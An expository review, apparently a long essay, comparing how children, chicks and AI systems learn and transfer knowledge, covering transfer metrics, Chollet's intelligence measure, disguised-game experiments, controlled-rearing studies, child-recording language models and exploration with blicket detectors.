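Three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, could each score 50 on an unfamiliar task for different reasons. Ana has a lot of experience and transfers little from each hour of it. Ben has a tenth of her experience and transfers ten times as much per hour. Cleo transfers nothing and would have scored 50 without any prior experience. An experimenter who has only the scores, however precise they are, cannot tell these cases apart. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different values of the quantity of interest would produce the same data.

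Another useful measurement is the score with relevant experience minus the score without it. The difference is 30 points for Ana, 30 for Ben and none for Cleo, which distinguishes Cleo from the other two. To distinguish Ana from Ben, the experimenter also needs to know how much experience each has had. Better still, she could give three similar learners 100 hours each and compare their scores, which would be 23, 50 and 50. Matching the hours is safer than dividing by them because real learners often improve most in the first hours, so dividing would unfairly favor a learner with little experience.

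The experimenter also needs to know what kind of experience each learner had. If Ben spent his 100 hours on tasks almost identical to the test, his high rate reflects that similarity and is weak evidence of how well he transfers what he learned. Testing all three learners on tasks that differ more and more from their earlier experience would show how quickly each one's advantage shrinks.

Researchers in reinforcement learning often compare agents with and without earlier training. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, list five common measures of the benefit:

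- the improvement in an agent's performance at the start of the new task, or "jumpstart"
- the improvement in its final performance
- the increase in the total reward it collects while learning
- that increase divided by the total for an agent without the earlier training, or "transfer ratio"
- the reduction in the time it needs to reach a set standard

These measures can disagree, and some depend on how the task awards points. If an agent with earlier training collects 1,000 points and an agent without it collects 500, the transfer ratio is (1,000 − 500) / 500 = 1. Giving both agents a 500-point bonus for taking part lowers the ratio to 0.5, although neither has learned any more or less.

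Researchers must also decide whether to count the time spent on earlier tasks. Taylor and Stone recommend counting it if the aim is to learn a hard task as quickly as possible overall, and ignoring it if the aim is to find out how well an agent reuses what it already knows. Counting it puts a six-year-old child at a large disadvantage, because all six years of her life are included.

*XPACE* (September 2026), a robotics paper, measured the effect of extra experience by comparing a robot-control model trained with and without added data on human behaviour. The added data cut the error in the model's predicted actions by 10.0% for behaviours that the robot data already covered well, and by 22.7% for behaviours missing from the robot data but common in the human data. There was no comparable benefit for behaviours missing from both.

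Taylor and Stone point out that people could take the same kind of test, with some of them training on a related task first, but warn that the comparison is easy to manipulate. If people are already good at the new task, earlier training will barely help them, while a machine that starts out performing badly may improve a great deal and seem to be better at transfer. This is a serious problem for studies of children. A child who gains nothing from an hour of pushing boxes may be poor at transfer, or she may have learned the same things years ago. Researchers can withhold the hour of training but can't remove her earlier experience, so they can't measure how she would perform without any relevant experience. Experiments that vary experience can only partly solve this problem.

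### Chollet's measure of intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with, what experience it received and how hard the tasks were to generalise to. ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle tests that began with Chollet's, still uses this definition. It explains that developers can raise a system's skill by using unlimited training data or building in unlimited knowledge, which hides how well the system itself generalises.

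With most of the subscripts left out, Chollet's formula is:

I = average over tasks of [ w · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Several terms rely on algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. The terms are:

- **θ and w:** θ is the level of skill that counts as success on a task, and w is the importance that the person measuring gives to that task.
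- **C and p(C):** C is a curriculum, the full series of situations and feedback that a system goes through in training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that never succeeds scores zero.
- **GD, generalisation difficulty:** the share of the shortest successful solution to the test that is still missing for someone who has the system's starting state and the shortest program that does best in training.
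- **P, priors:** the share of the test solution that the system's starting state already provides.
- **E, experience:** the relevant information that training supplies, as a proportion of the whole solution. At each step, only information that the system does not already have counts.

The shortest rule that works for the tutorial levels of the arena game may be something like "steer towards the green sphere". That rule provides little of what a player needs for the pillar task, so the generalisation difficulty is high. The difficulty is zero for the held-back pictures of stars and moons, because the position-based rule that worked in training also works for them.

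Priors and experience are in the denominator, so a system gets less credit for a skill if it started with more priors or received more experience. Suppose, again with invented values, that GD is 0.6 and P is 0.1 for both Ana and Ben, but E is 0.9 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben. The final ratio in the formula is then 0.6 for Ana and 2.0 for Ben, because Ben needed less experience to reach the same score.

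No one can work out these values for a real child. No general method can compute algorithmic complexity, even for a program with published code. To calculate P, researchers would need a complete description of what a child starts with, which nativists and their opponents disagree about. To calculate E, they would need a record of every relevant experience she had and what she already knew at the time. A six-year-old who has been awake for twelve hours a day has had about 26,000 waking hours, and no one knows how many of them help with the pillar.

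Children's and AI agents' hours of experience also differ in kind. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025) notes that infants see a few individual things again and again, in varied ways. The researchers trained image models either on "lumpy" sets of this kind or on sets spread evenly across many things. The lumpy training led to better recognition of new examples across all the models and data sets. The same amount of experience could therefore be more useful to one learner than to another.

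A child's result can also depend on the chosen starting point for training. If training starts at birth, her everyday life counts as experience (E), including information she received but failed to take in. If it starts with the game's tutorial, only what she has learned from everyday life counts, as part of her priors (P). The later starting point therefore favours a child who learned little from a great deal of experience.

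Chollet recognised that measuring priors directly is generally impractical, so he proposed controlling them with tests that require only a short, explicit list of priors, as close as possible to those humans are born with. He took the list from Spelke's work on core knowledge. Such a test is fair to people who have these concepts, however they acquired them, but it cannot measure how efficiently they did so.

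People also disagree about how to define intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, one speaker accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Transfer raises a similar problem, because a child who needs six years of experience to solve the pillar task may be less efficient than an ideal learner but has still used what she learned in one situation to succeed in a very different one.

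### Three explanations and what they predict

*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell's summary of her lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, describes how developmental psychologists tried to separate two explanations of one result. In a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and almost all of them reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful behaviour. Another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. In 2012 they varied which scenes included the bounce, and infants preferred the puppet whose scenes included it. The original study's first author objected that the new scenes had made the climber's goal less clear. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference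 for the helper.

The result of the arena game has at least three possible explanations. One is that the agents lacked relevant experience. If so, the same kind of agent should solve the pillar task after training with food in high places and objects that knock other objects over, even if it has never encountered food on a pillar. Children without such experience should fail the task.

This explanation is still possible, despite two later results that seem to count against it. Dreamer-v3 and PPO did badly even after training on the test tasks. An agent that fails on tasks it has practised has a problem with learning, which has to be resolved before its transfer can be judged, and Voudouris, Slater and colleagues thought that more training and a better curriculum could help. The language models in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* also did worse than the children,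 despite having trained on far more text and images than any child will ever see. But they had little or no practice at moving around, so the explanation could still be right if the experience that matters is experience of acting.

Shanahan and Mitchell favour another explanation, that the agents could not form sufficiently general concepts. If so, extra experience should help mainly on tasks that resemble it, and the benefit should shrink quickly as tasks become less similar to it. The agents' poor results in the oddly coloured arena fit this prediction, but they also fit the first explanation, because an agent trained under only one colour scheme has had no chance to learn that colour is irrelevant. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give children and agents the same experience, check that they do equally well on similar tasks, and then compare them on distant ones.

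With very large models, it is hard even to tell which tasks differ greatly from those in training. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a cup researchers call "unseen" may closely resemble examples from a model's earlier training. It recommends that researchers report how far that training covered each factor in a generalisation claim, such as objects, scenes or instructions.

The remaining explanation is that the agents lacked innate structure, such as a built-in tendency to divide a scene into solid, lasting objects. If so, agents given a child's experience would still fall behind, and building in the right structure would let them succeed with less training. An agent without the structure might eventually learn it, so the difference would be mostly in speed. Researchers would therefore have to compare how quickly agents with and without the structure improve on the same experience,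 which they cannot do from a single test score.

The three explanations are compatible and hard to separate. Shanahan and Mitchell suggest that language gives infants a ready-made way to divide the world into objects and relations. They cite a 2021 study by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, in which agents had to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. Agents that also had to describe the objects in words during training did better, even though the test involved no language. The children in the arena game, unlike the 2019 agents, had heard people describe objects since infancy, so if they were better at abstraction, that may be partly a result of experience.

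## Experiments that remove or match prior experience

Researchers cannot remove a child's prior experience to see how the child would do without it, but they can get part of the answer in two ways. They can disguise a task so that the player's knowledge no longer helps, or they can control everything a young animal experiences from birth, give a machine the same experiences, and test both.

### A video game in disguise

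In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) disguised a browser game. The player steers a small robot up a screen of platforms and ladders, past spikes and an angry pink monster, to pick up a key and take it to a door. Touching the monster or the spikes restarts the game. The researchers asked people to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but did not tell them the goal.

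They then made other versions of the game with the same structure, reward and shortest route, but with different pictures, physics or controls. A new group of 120 people played each version. All the players were adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Some versions hid affordances, which are the actions an object makes possible, such as climbing a ladder or standing on a platform.

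| Version | What changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Meaning hidden | Plain coloured blocks replaced the objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Meaning reversed | Dangers looked like coins and ice cream, and the key and door looked like dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden | As in "meaning hidden", with decoy blocks all along the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
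| Affordances hidden | Textures like those of the platforms and ladders filled the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Similarity hidden | As in "affordances hidden", and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Odd ladders | Climbing required alternate presses of left and right | 3.6 | 6 |
| Sideways gravity | The whole game was on its side | about 3 | more than the original |
| Reversed keys | Each arrow key did the opposite of what it usually does | about 3 | more than the original |
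| All four visual cues hidden | No visible clue to objects, meaning, affordances or similarity | 20 | 40 |

The players' routes help explain the slower times. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 people reached the key first. Players of the original game had recognized the key and the door and worked out what the game would reward without being told.

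Disguised screens might also just be harder to make out. To check, the researchers tested a reinforcement-learning agent, which earned an extra reward for exploring, on similarly disguised screens. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the agents of the time. Hiding meaning, objects or affordances did not significantly change the number of actions the agent needed. Hiding similarity nearly doubled that number, perhaps because the agent's convolutional network is designed to rely on similar things looking similar.

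These averages include only the agent's successful runs, five for each version, so they would not show whether a disguise made the agent fail more often. Still, the results make it unlikely that visual clutter alone slowed people down.

The small game also gives a rough idea of how much prior knowledge contributes to people's lead over the agent. Forty adults finished it in about 3,000 actions. Another forty needed about 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were. The agent took about 4 million actions with either set of textures, so it needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people in the original game and about 600 times as many in the altered one.

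Dubey and colleagues cite earlier work that also linked people's speed at new tasks to what they already know, including *Human Learning in Atari* by Tsividis and colleagues (2017). Atari games were then a standard test for reinforcement-learning agents, which took millions of actions to solve even the simplest ones. With the disguises, Dubey and colleagues could also estimate how much each kind of knowledge matters.

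### Which knowledge mattered most

Dubey and colleagues rank the knowledge that players used. The idea that distinct objects are worth investigating comes first, followed by the idea that things that look alike behave alike, then meaning and affordances, and finally how to interact with particular objects. The researchers note that babies acquire this knowledge in roughly the same order. Babies have some notion of objects by two months and begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, but cannot quickly recognise individual objects until about 18 to 24 months.

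The data support a distinction between general and specific knowledge better than they support the exact order. The versions without visible objects and without similarity took almost the same time, 7.7 and 7.6 minutes, and differed significantly only in deaths. Each also included the changes from an easier version. Hiding objects added 3.4 minutes to the version that already hid meaning, while hiding similarity added 2.9 minutes to the version that already hid affordances. Hiding affordances had also added 2.9 minutes to the original, so by this measure similarity and affordances mattered equally.

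Players also seem to make up for the loss of one kind of knowledge by using another. If the delays from hiding each cue simply added up, the game would have taken about 13.5 minutes with all four hidden. It took 20 minutes, which is probably an underestimate, because so many people gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many who finished said they could do it only by memorising the game.

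Prior knowledge can also make players do worse. In another small game, a robot and a princess were visible, and further rewards were hidden in the empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. Prior knowledge helps only when the game follows the rules that the player already knows, as most games do, including the arena game that the children played.

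In the version with the hardest disguise, people still knew that things fall, that the left key moves a character left, and that games have goals. The researchers struggled with a game that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. So the 20-minute average does not measure how fast a person would learn with no relevant experience.

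Disguising a game also makes players' knowledge useless without showing where that knowledge came from. An adult may investigate distinct objects because evolution prepared her to, because she learned to as a baby, or because she has played other games, so the study can't separate innate knowledge from transfer. It also doesn't show how much a six-year-old relies on each kind of knowledge, since a child may know less than an adult about keys, doors and the conventions of platform games.

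### Chicks and networks in the same room

Controlled rearing means raising an animal, or training a model, on a fully known and limited set of experiences before testing it. Nobody could do this to a human baby, but chicks can walk on their first day and grow up without a parent. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University hatches them in darkness and raises each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls.

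For the first week, a chick sees only one object, a virtual one that rocks back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. The chick imprints on this object, as it would on its mother, and tries to stay near it. In the second week, the familiar object appears on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. A trial counts as correct if the chick spends more time near the familiar object.

The familiar object now appears from twelve ranges of angles, eleven of them new. The unfamiliar object has the same size and colour, and appears from the angles at which the chick saw the familiar one during the first week. On most trials, the unfamiliar object is therefore closer, pixel by pixel, to what the chick remembers. A chick that relied on matching pictures would go to the wrong screen on those trials, but 87% of the chicks reliably recognised the familiar object from new angles.

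To give machines the same visual experience, the laboratory built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine, moved a virtual camera around it, and trained networks only on the camera's pictures. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) tested vision transformers, which many researchers thought needed huge amounts of data. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Unlike a convolutional network, it has no built-in assumption that neighbouring parts of a picture belong together.

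The training used no labels. It relied on the fact that pictures taken a moment apart usually show the same thing. The network turns each picture into a string of numbers, or code, and training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log [ (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the similarities between the code for the current picture and the codes for the next two. The sum in the denominator covers the similarities to all the other pictures in the batch, and τ, which the researchers set to 0.5, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when pictures from the same 300 milliseconds get similar codes and other pictures get different ones.

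After training, the researchers fixed the network's weights and added a simple classifier, which learned to use the codes to tell the two objects apart. They tested the classifier on angles it had not trained on. Transformers of all four sizes matched or beat the chicks, though the smallest did worse than the others. Convolutional networks with the same kind of training did somewhat better than the transformers.

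Researchers can also test a network before training, because its final score alone doesn't show how much it gained from experience. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, a 10-layer convolutional network scored 60.1% before training and 88.9% after, on a task where guessing would score 50%. A 34-layer network scored 76.1% before training and gained only 4.2 percentage points. Most of the larger network's success came from its design, which corresponds to what a chick is born with.

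The networks' errors also resembled the chicks'. Almost all the networks that learned from the order of the pictures in time matched the average chick's pattern of easy and hard angles as closely as a typical chick did. This makes it more likely that networks and chicks rely on similar features, though the same angles could be difficult for two different methods.

### How well the experience matched

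The networks got help that the chicks did not. In the main test, the classifier was trained on labelled pictures of both objects from eleven of the twelve ranges of angles. The chicks had spent their first week seeing one object from one range, without labels. When the researchers trained the classifier on a single range, its scores fell but stayed well above chance.

A stricter test in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* used no labels. The researchers added a component that learned to redraw pictures of the familiar object from the network's codes. If the network recognised that object from a new angle, the component should redraw it more accurately than the unfamiliar one. The convolutional network passed this test, as did three of the four sizes of transformer.

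The amount of experience is harder to compare. The transformers trained on 80,000 pictures, which the virtual camera took at ten per second. If an animal's visual system also learns from about ten views per second, and a newborn chick is awake half the time, it gets about 430,000 views on its first day and 3 million in its first week. By that count, the chicks had far more views to learn from than the networks did.

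But Pandey and colleagues trained each transformer on its 80,000 pictures 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations, more than twice the chick's weekly total. The transformers therefore needed no more varied visual experience than the chicks, but whether they needed more practice depends on how one counts repeated pictures and how often a chick's brain replays what it has seen.

The test also requires only fairly narrow transfer, since the learner just has to recognise the same object from a new angle. Networks trained on head-camera video of adults going about their day did about as well as networks trained in the bare chamber. Either seeing a single object from many positions provides nearly all the experience this skill requires, or the test is too easy to show what richer experience adds. The test provides little evidence about wider transfer, such as some children achieved in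 the pillar task.

### When the machine has to act

The networks only had to classify pictures from a camera they did not control, whereas a chick has to walk to its object. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, put reinforcement-learning agents into the virtual chamber and let them choose where to go. They divided 312 agents equally among three training methods and four versions of the chamber. Each agent's reward came from its own measure of how novel its view was, not from approaching the object.

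| Measure | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent near the familiar object when the other screen was blank | 88% | 59% |
| Share that developed a preference for the familiar object | 100% | 37% |
| Share that recognised it from new angles | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like the picture they had seen in training. The agents also varied far more than the chicks did, even when the agents had the same design and trained in the same chamber.

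Although the agents and the chicks had lived in the same surroundings, the difference in their behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that the agents were worse learners. Evolution has given chicks a drive to stay near a familiar object, while the agents' rewards favoured new sights. An agent might therefore recognise the object but have no reason to go to it. With one of the three training methods, the agents spent exactly half their time near the object, as they would if they had no preference.

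The agents' visual systems also had only two convolutional layers, making them much simpler than the networks that had done well on the classification test. Experience that depends on movement is hard to match in any case, because an agent and a chick that choose where to look will soon have seen different things, even in identical rooms.

The chicks also have expectations that they did not learn from their surroundings. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), researchers raised chicks in a virtual world where nothing ever passed behind anything else. They then hid the chicks' object behind one of two screens. All eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen when they had watched the object move there. Seven of the eight also did so in a harder version, where they could not see the object's final movement.

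Eight chicks is a small group, but results this consistent are unlikely to be luck. The chicks had never seen an object hidden, so they can't have learned from examples of hiding. They may have been born with the expectation, or have formed it from other experience. Earlier work from the same laboratory suggests that some experience is necessary, because chicks develop object permanence only if they have seen objects move slowly and smoothly.

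Matching what two learners see therefore does not control for evolution. Natural selection has shaped a chick's brain and drives over a very long time, while people choose a network's structure and training method, often after trying many. Activity in the developing eye also shapes the visual system before hatching. But each chick grew up alone, so social teaching cannot explain the chicks' advantage over the agents. The chicks also could not learn by handling their object, which was only an image on a screen.

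### Learning from one child's recordings

With human children, researchers can only record some of what a child sees and hears and train a model on the recording. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues published a model trained on recordings from one child, Sam. According to Scientific American, these were 61 hours of video and transcribed speech from a head-mounted camera he wore occasionally between the ages of six and 25 months. The model learned to connect words with the images that accompanied them.

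In the test, the model received a written word, with no audio, and had to choose the matching picture from four, so guessing would give 25%. It was right 62% of the time, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*. In Science News's *How do babies learn words?*, Evan Kidd, a psycholinguist who was not involved, said that infants may not need many specialised built-in mechanisms for this kind of learning.

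If Sam was awake for twelve hours a day, the recordings cover less than 1% of his waking life over those months, so the model had much less to learn from than he did. But its task was easier in other ways. The transcripts had already divided continuous speech into words, which a baby has to learn to do. The model also didn't have to choose where to look, because Sam had pointed the camera by turning his head towards whatever interested him.

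The results show that some word meanings can be learned without built-in knowledge of language, but they don't show that Sam learned them that way. They also cover only matching words to things in view, whereas a toddler can use a word to ask for something that isn't there.

### A thousand days of speech

A much denser set of recordings became available in 2026. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes cameras and microphones that ran in 15 American homes with 17 infants for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. In *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton group behind the project trained a separate model on the speech around each of eight of the children.

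Each model started with random weights and no prior information about speech sounds or words. One part learned to sort the sound into 20-millisecond units, and another learned to predict the next unit. The models received each day's speech in the order the child had heard it. The daily amount rose from two hours in the early months to eight by the age of 14 months.

After about 12 to 15 months of simulated life, the models had learned units that corresponded to nearly all of the 39 speech sounds of English. The researchers then compared the models' progress with the children's on a standard checklist of 649 early words. Each month, parents reported which of these words their child understood. On average, the children and their models reached the same points on the list within 22 days of each other.

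The researchers had built part of that agreement into the models. They used the age at which each child understood 50 words to set how often that child's model updated its weights, and the age at which the child knew half the list to set when the model's word learning would speed up. They also chose the number of repetitions that gave the best fit. It is therefore not surprising that children and models knew half the list at similar ages. The models only partly matched the steepness of the children's learning curves.

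Knowing a word also meant different things for the children and the models. Parents ticked the words their child understood, whereas the researchers counted a word for the model once it had confidently predicted the word's sounds at least fifteen times. A model could do that for "ball" by learning which sounds go together, without any idea that balls are round or that people throw them.

The results of the experiments that varied the amount of speech don't depend on how well the models matched the children. For the child the researchers call Coral, a model given 10% of the daily speech learned none of the 649 words in two simulated years. With 30% it learned 80, and with 70% it learned about nine-tenths as many as with all of it. Because the researchers had tuned the model to the full amount, these results don't mean that a child who heard 30% as much speech would learn only 80 words.

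Even the smallest of these amounts is several hundred hours of speech, much more than the 61 hours Vong's model learned from. This is probably because Vong's model received written words paired with pictures, while Coral's had to find the words in the sound. Hours are a poor way to compare learners' experience unless that experience comes in the same form.

At the end of each simulated day, the models also replayed speech from that day and earlier ones, with recent days more likely to come up. The researchers modelled this on the way a sleeping brain seems to reactivate recent memories. Coral's model learned very little from one pass through each day's speech, and needed about 25 to 30 passes to do well. Raviv and colleagues take this as a sign that replay helps children learn. It could equally mean that the model learns less efficiently than a child and needs more repetition.

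The models' input was a simplified version of home life. The researchers transcribed the speech and had a computer read the transcripts aloud in a few clear adult voices, which removed background noise, overlapping talk and most of the speakers' natural intonation. The input also left out the faces, gestures and objects that accompany speech at home, and nobody responded to anything the models did.

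### Language models with a child's ration of text

The BabyLM challenge asks researchers to train language models on amounts and kinds of text closer to what a child encounters. Two of its standard models use the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. One was trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million. The text came from several collections, including transcripts of conversations with children.

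In *BABYREASONINGBENCH*, Dhole (2026) tested both models on written versions of 19 tasks from developmental psychology. One asks where a person will look for an object that was moved while she was away. Others involve analogies, cause and effect, or whether disturbing a row of objects changes how many there are. GPT-5.2, a much larger model, generated the questions, and Dhole checked and edited them. For each question, Dhole counted the answer to which the tested model assigned the highest probability as its choice.

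The model trained on 10 million words scored 52.15% on average, and the one trained on 100 million scored 53.59%. Each of the 19 tasks had 11 questions, so the model trained on ten times as much text answered three more questions correctly, 112 compared with 109. If most of the questions offered two choices, both models scored close to chance.

The results for single tasks vary much more. With the larger training set, the score on physical cause and effect rose from 7 out of 11 to 11 out of 11, while the score on working out causal structure fell from 9 to 2. These large swings in both directions suggest the models were responding partly to the wording of the questions. Dhole also warns that performance depends strongly on the format.

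No children took these tests. Dhole lists the ages at which children succeed on the original versions, but those versions often use puppets, toys or a machine that lights up, and some measure only where a baby looks. A model that fails a written question may lack the reasoning, or it may never have learned how multiple-choice questions work. Dhole notes that most of the written tasks are trivial for the leading models of 2026, so the low scores apply to small models trained on little text.

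### How much language and vision each learner gets

Estimates of how many words children hear depend on the age at which counting stops and which speech is included. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, estimates that toddlers have heard 10 to 30 million words by the time they begin to produce sentences, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*. Frank adds that training GPT-2 on 30 million words produces "a nonsense generator".

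In *Baby Geniuses*, Oppenheimer (2026) reports that Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, estimates that today's large language models train on 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child ever hears. Yu does not specify a model or age. The model's training data would be 300 billion to 3 trillion words if the child has heard 30 million, or 1 trillion to 10 trillion if she has heard 100 million.

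| Learner | Estimated experience | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Toddler beginning to form sentences | 10 to 30 million words | Frank's estimate, which Wilkins reports |
| Coral, in a year | About 10 million words | All speech near the child counts, for up to eight hours a day |
| BabyLM models | 10 million or 100 million words | Each text counts once, however often the model reads it |
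| Large language model in 2026 | 10,000 to 100,000 times a child's total | Yu's estimate, which Oppenheimer reports |
| Newborn chick, in a week | About 3 million views | Ten views a second, awake half the time |
| Network in the virtual chamber | 80,000 pictures | Each picture counts once, although the network sees it many times |

Coral's total depends heavily on how words are counted. The child's model received about 10 million words a year if each word is counted once, but processed about 250 million if all 25 passes are counted. A child may also miss speech near her because she is absorbed in something else. Raviv and colleagues assumed that all eight children had the same number of attentive hours at a given age.

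Children and AI systems may differ much less in how much visual experience they have than in how much language they have, and children may even have more visual experience. At ten views a second, a child awake for twelve hours a day gets about 158 million views a year. Pandey and colleagues describe ImageNet, a collection widely used to train vision systems, as containing millions of images of more than 20,000 kinds of object. But most of a child's views are nearly the same as the one before, unlike ImageNet's pictures. Large vision-language models also train on much bigger collections than ImageNet.

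Even for language, some of children's apparent efficiency may come from experience that a word count leaves out. A child hears "cup" while reaching for one, whereas a language model gets the word surrounded by other words. Touch and sight may make each word more useful to the child, so the size of the gap does not show that children learn more from the words themselves.

Children also influence what they learn from. Yu and colleagues recorded the eye movements of toddlers and parents as they read picture books together. According to Oppenheimer, the toddlers' pointing did more than their parents' to focus attention and clarify what a word meant, and the toddlers learned words more efficiently when they took the lead. A model trained on a recording of such a session cannot point at a picture to find out what it is called.

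## Exploring and learning what causes what

A toddler who points at a picture to hear its name is choosing part of what she learns. Such choices matter for transfer because a learner can reuse only what she has experienced. Likewise, a reinforcement-learning agent trains only on the situations its own actions lead to, so it learns nothing about ramps if it never finds one.

Babies explore selectively. *Exploring Exploration* (Kosoy, Collins and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which 11-month-olds preferred investigating an object that had seemed to break a physical law to investigating an unfamiliar toy. Engineers usually make agents explore by adding a reward for unfamiliar places or for outcomes the agent failed to predict. This method's weakness is that the agent has to come across something interesting by chance before the reward can bring it back.

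### Children in a maze

Kosoy and colleagues wanted to compare children's exploration with that of agents in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional environment built for training AI. They made a controller that gave children the same four moves as an agent: forward, back, turn left and turn right. When they published, they were still collecting data from the children and had not run any trained agents.

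In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds explored a maze for three minutes with no goal. They then looked for a "gummy" in a maze with the same layout, and looked again with the direct route blocked. The researchers divided the maze into cells and sorted the children into three groups by the share of cells they had visited while exploring. The children who explored least saw about 22% of the maze and later took 95 steps on average to find the gummy. The middle group saw 44% and took 89 steps, and the children who explored most saw 71% and took 66.

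The children chose how much to explore, so this apparent transfer from free play to a later search may have another explanation. A child who was comfortable with the controller would probably cover more ground and also find the gummy sooner. Exploring more also had no detectable benefit once the direct route was blocked, when a good mental map should have been especially useful. Randomly assigning children to see more or less of the maze would be a better test.

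The only artificial agent compared with the children was depth-first search, a simple program that follows a path to its end and then backs up to the last junction with an unexplored branch. At junctions, the children's choices matched this strategy 90% of the time when they had no goal and 96% when they were looking for the gummy. Kosoy, Collins and Chan (2020), in a companion article also called *Exploring exploration*, suggest that a goal makes children more systematic. But the search for the gummy always came second, so practice could explain the difference just as well.

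In another experiment, with children aged four to six, researchers laid a trail of apples to the goal for some of the children. They expected these children to learn only the trail and to struggle when it was blocked. In the early data, these children explored less than the others but coped with the blocked route just as well. The researchers predicted that some agents would never find the goal in that situation, but left testing this to later work.

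### The blicket detector

A maze can show how much of a place a child explores, but it gives the child little to learn about causes. To study how children learn what causes what, many psychologists use the blicket detector, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. It is a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on it. Those blocks are called "blickets", a made-up word, and children can't tell which blocks are blickets by looking at them.

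The box may follow a one-block (disjunctive) rule, where any single blicket turns it on, or a two-block (conjunctive) rule, where it takes two blickets at once. A child who has played with several boxes may form an overhypothesis, a general belief about what kind of rule to expect. She can then apply that belief to a new box with new blocks, even though what she learned about the old blocks doesn't help her.

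Bayes' rule shows how this works. Suppose a learner thinks that either 90% of such boxes need two blocks or only 10% do. Most devices she knows respond to a single cause, so she gives the first possibility a probability of just 0.2. For her, the chance that a new box needs two blocks is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. She then sees two boxes that clearly need two blocks each. To update, she multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well it predicted what she saw, and divides by the total:

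P(most boxes need two blocks) = (0.2 × 0.9²) / (0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1²) = 0.162 / 0.170 ≈ 0.95

The chance that the next box needs two blocks is now 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.86.

That box comes with blocks A, B and C, and she knows that two of them are blickets. Block A does nothing alone, but A and B together turn the box on. Either A and B are the blickets and the box needs two, or B and C are the blickets and B turned it on by itself. Both explanations fit equally well, so she has to rely on her overhypothesis from the earlier boxes. She gives an 86% chance that A is a blicket, whereas someone who had not seen those boxes would say 26%. Because she is still unsure which explanation is right, she can next try C alone, which will turn the box on only if one blicket is enough.

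An overhypothesis can also mislead. In 2014 Christopher Lucas and colleagues showed preschoolers and adults evidence that a box needed two blocks to activate it. The preschoolers readily accepted this, while the adults tended to keep assuming that one was enough. The adults' far greater experience with devices seems to have made them slower to learn how an unusual one worked.

### What children tried on a new box

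In these earlier studies, the experimenter chose what went on the box. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let 85 four- and five-year-olds experiment for themselves with a box on a screen. The children first watched a video of two other boxes. For 45 of them, the video showed that one box needed two blocks and the other needed one; for the other 40, it left both rules unclear. All the children then got a third box with new blocks and heard that it could work like either of the first two.

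| What the video showed | Rule of the new box | Children | Average tests | Different combinations tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of rule | Two-block | 22 | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| Both kinds of rule | One-block | 23 | 15.4 | 5.4 |
| Neither rule clearly | Two-block | 20 | 12.2 | 3.9 |
| Neither rule clearly | One-block | 20 | 9.0 | 3.7 |

Of the children who had seen both rules at work, 71% collected enough evidence to determine which blocks were blickets, compared with 32% of the others. Unlike the comparisons in the arena game, this one measures transfer directly, because the groups differed in what they had learned from two boxes, and that changed what they did with a third. The benefit for their answers was smaller, and the children who had seen both rules were clearly better at naming the blickets only when the new box followed the one-block rule.

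Kosoy and colleagues also wrote programs that always chose the most useful test. These programs needed about four tests on average to identify the rule and the blickets. The children ran two to four times as many tests, but many still lacked the evidence they needed. About two thirds of the children tried the same blocks in a different order, and nearly a fifth tested the box with nothing on it.

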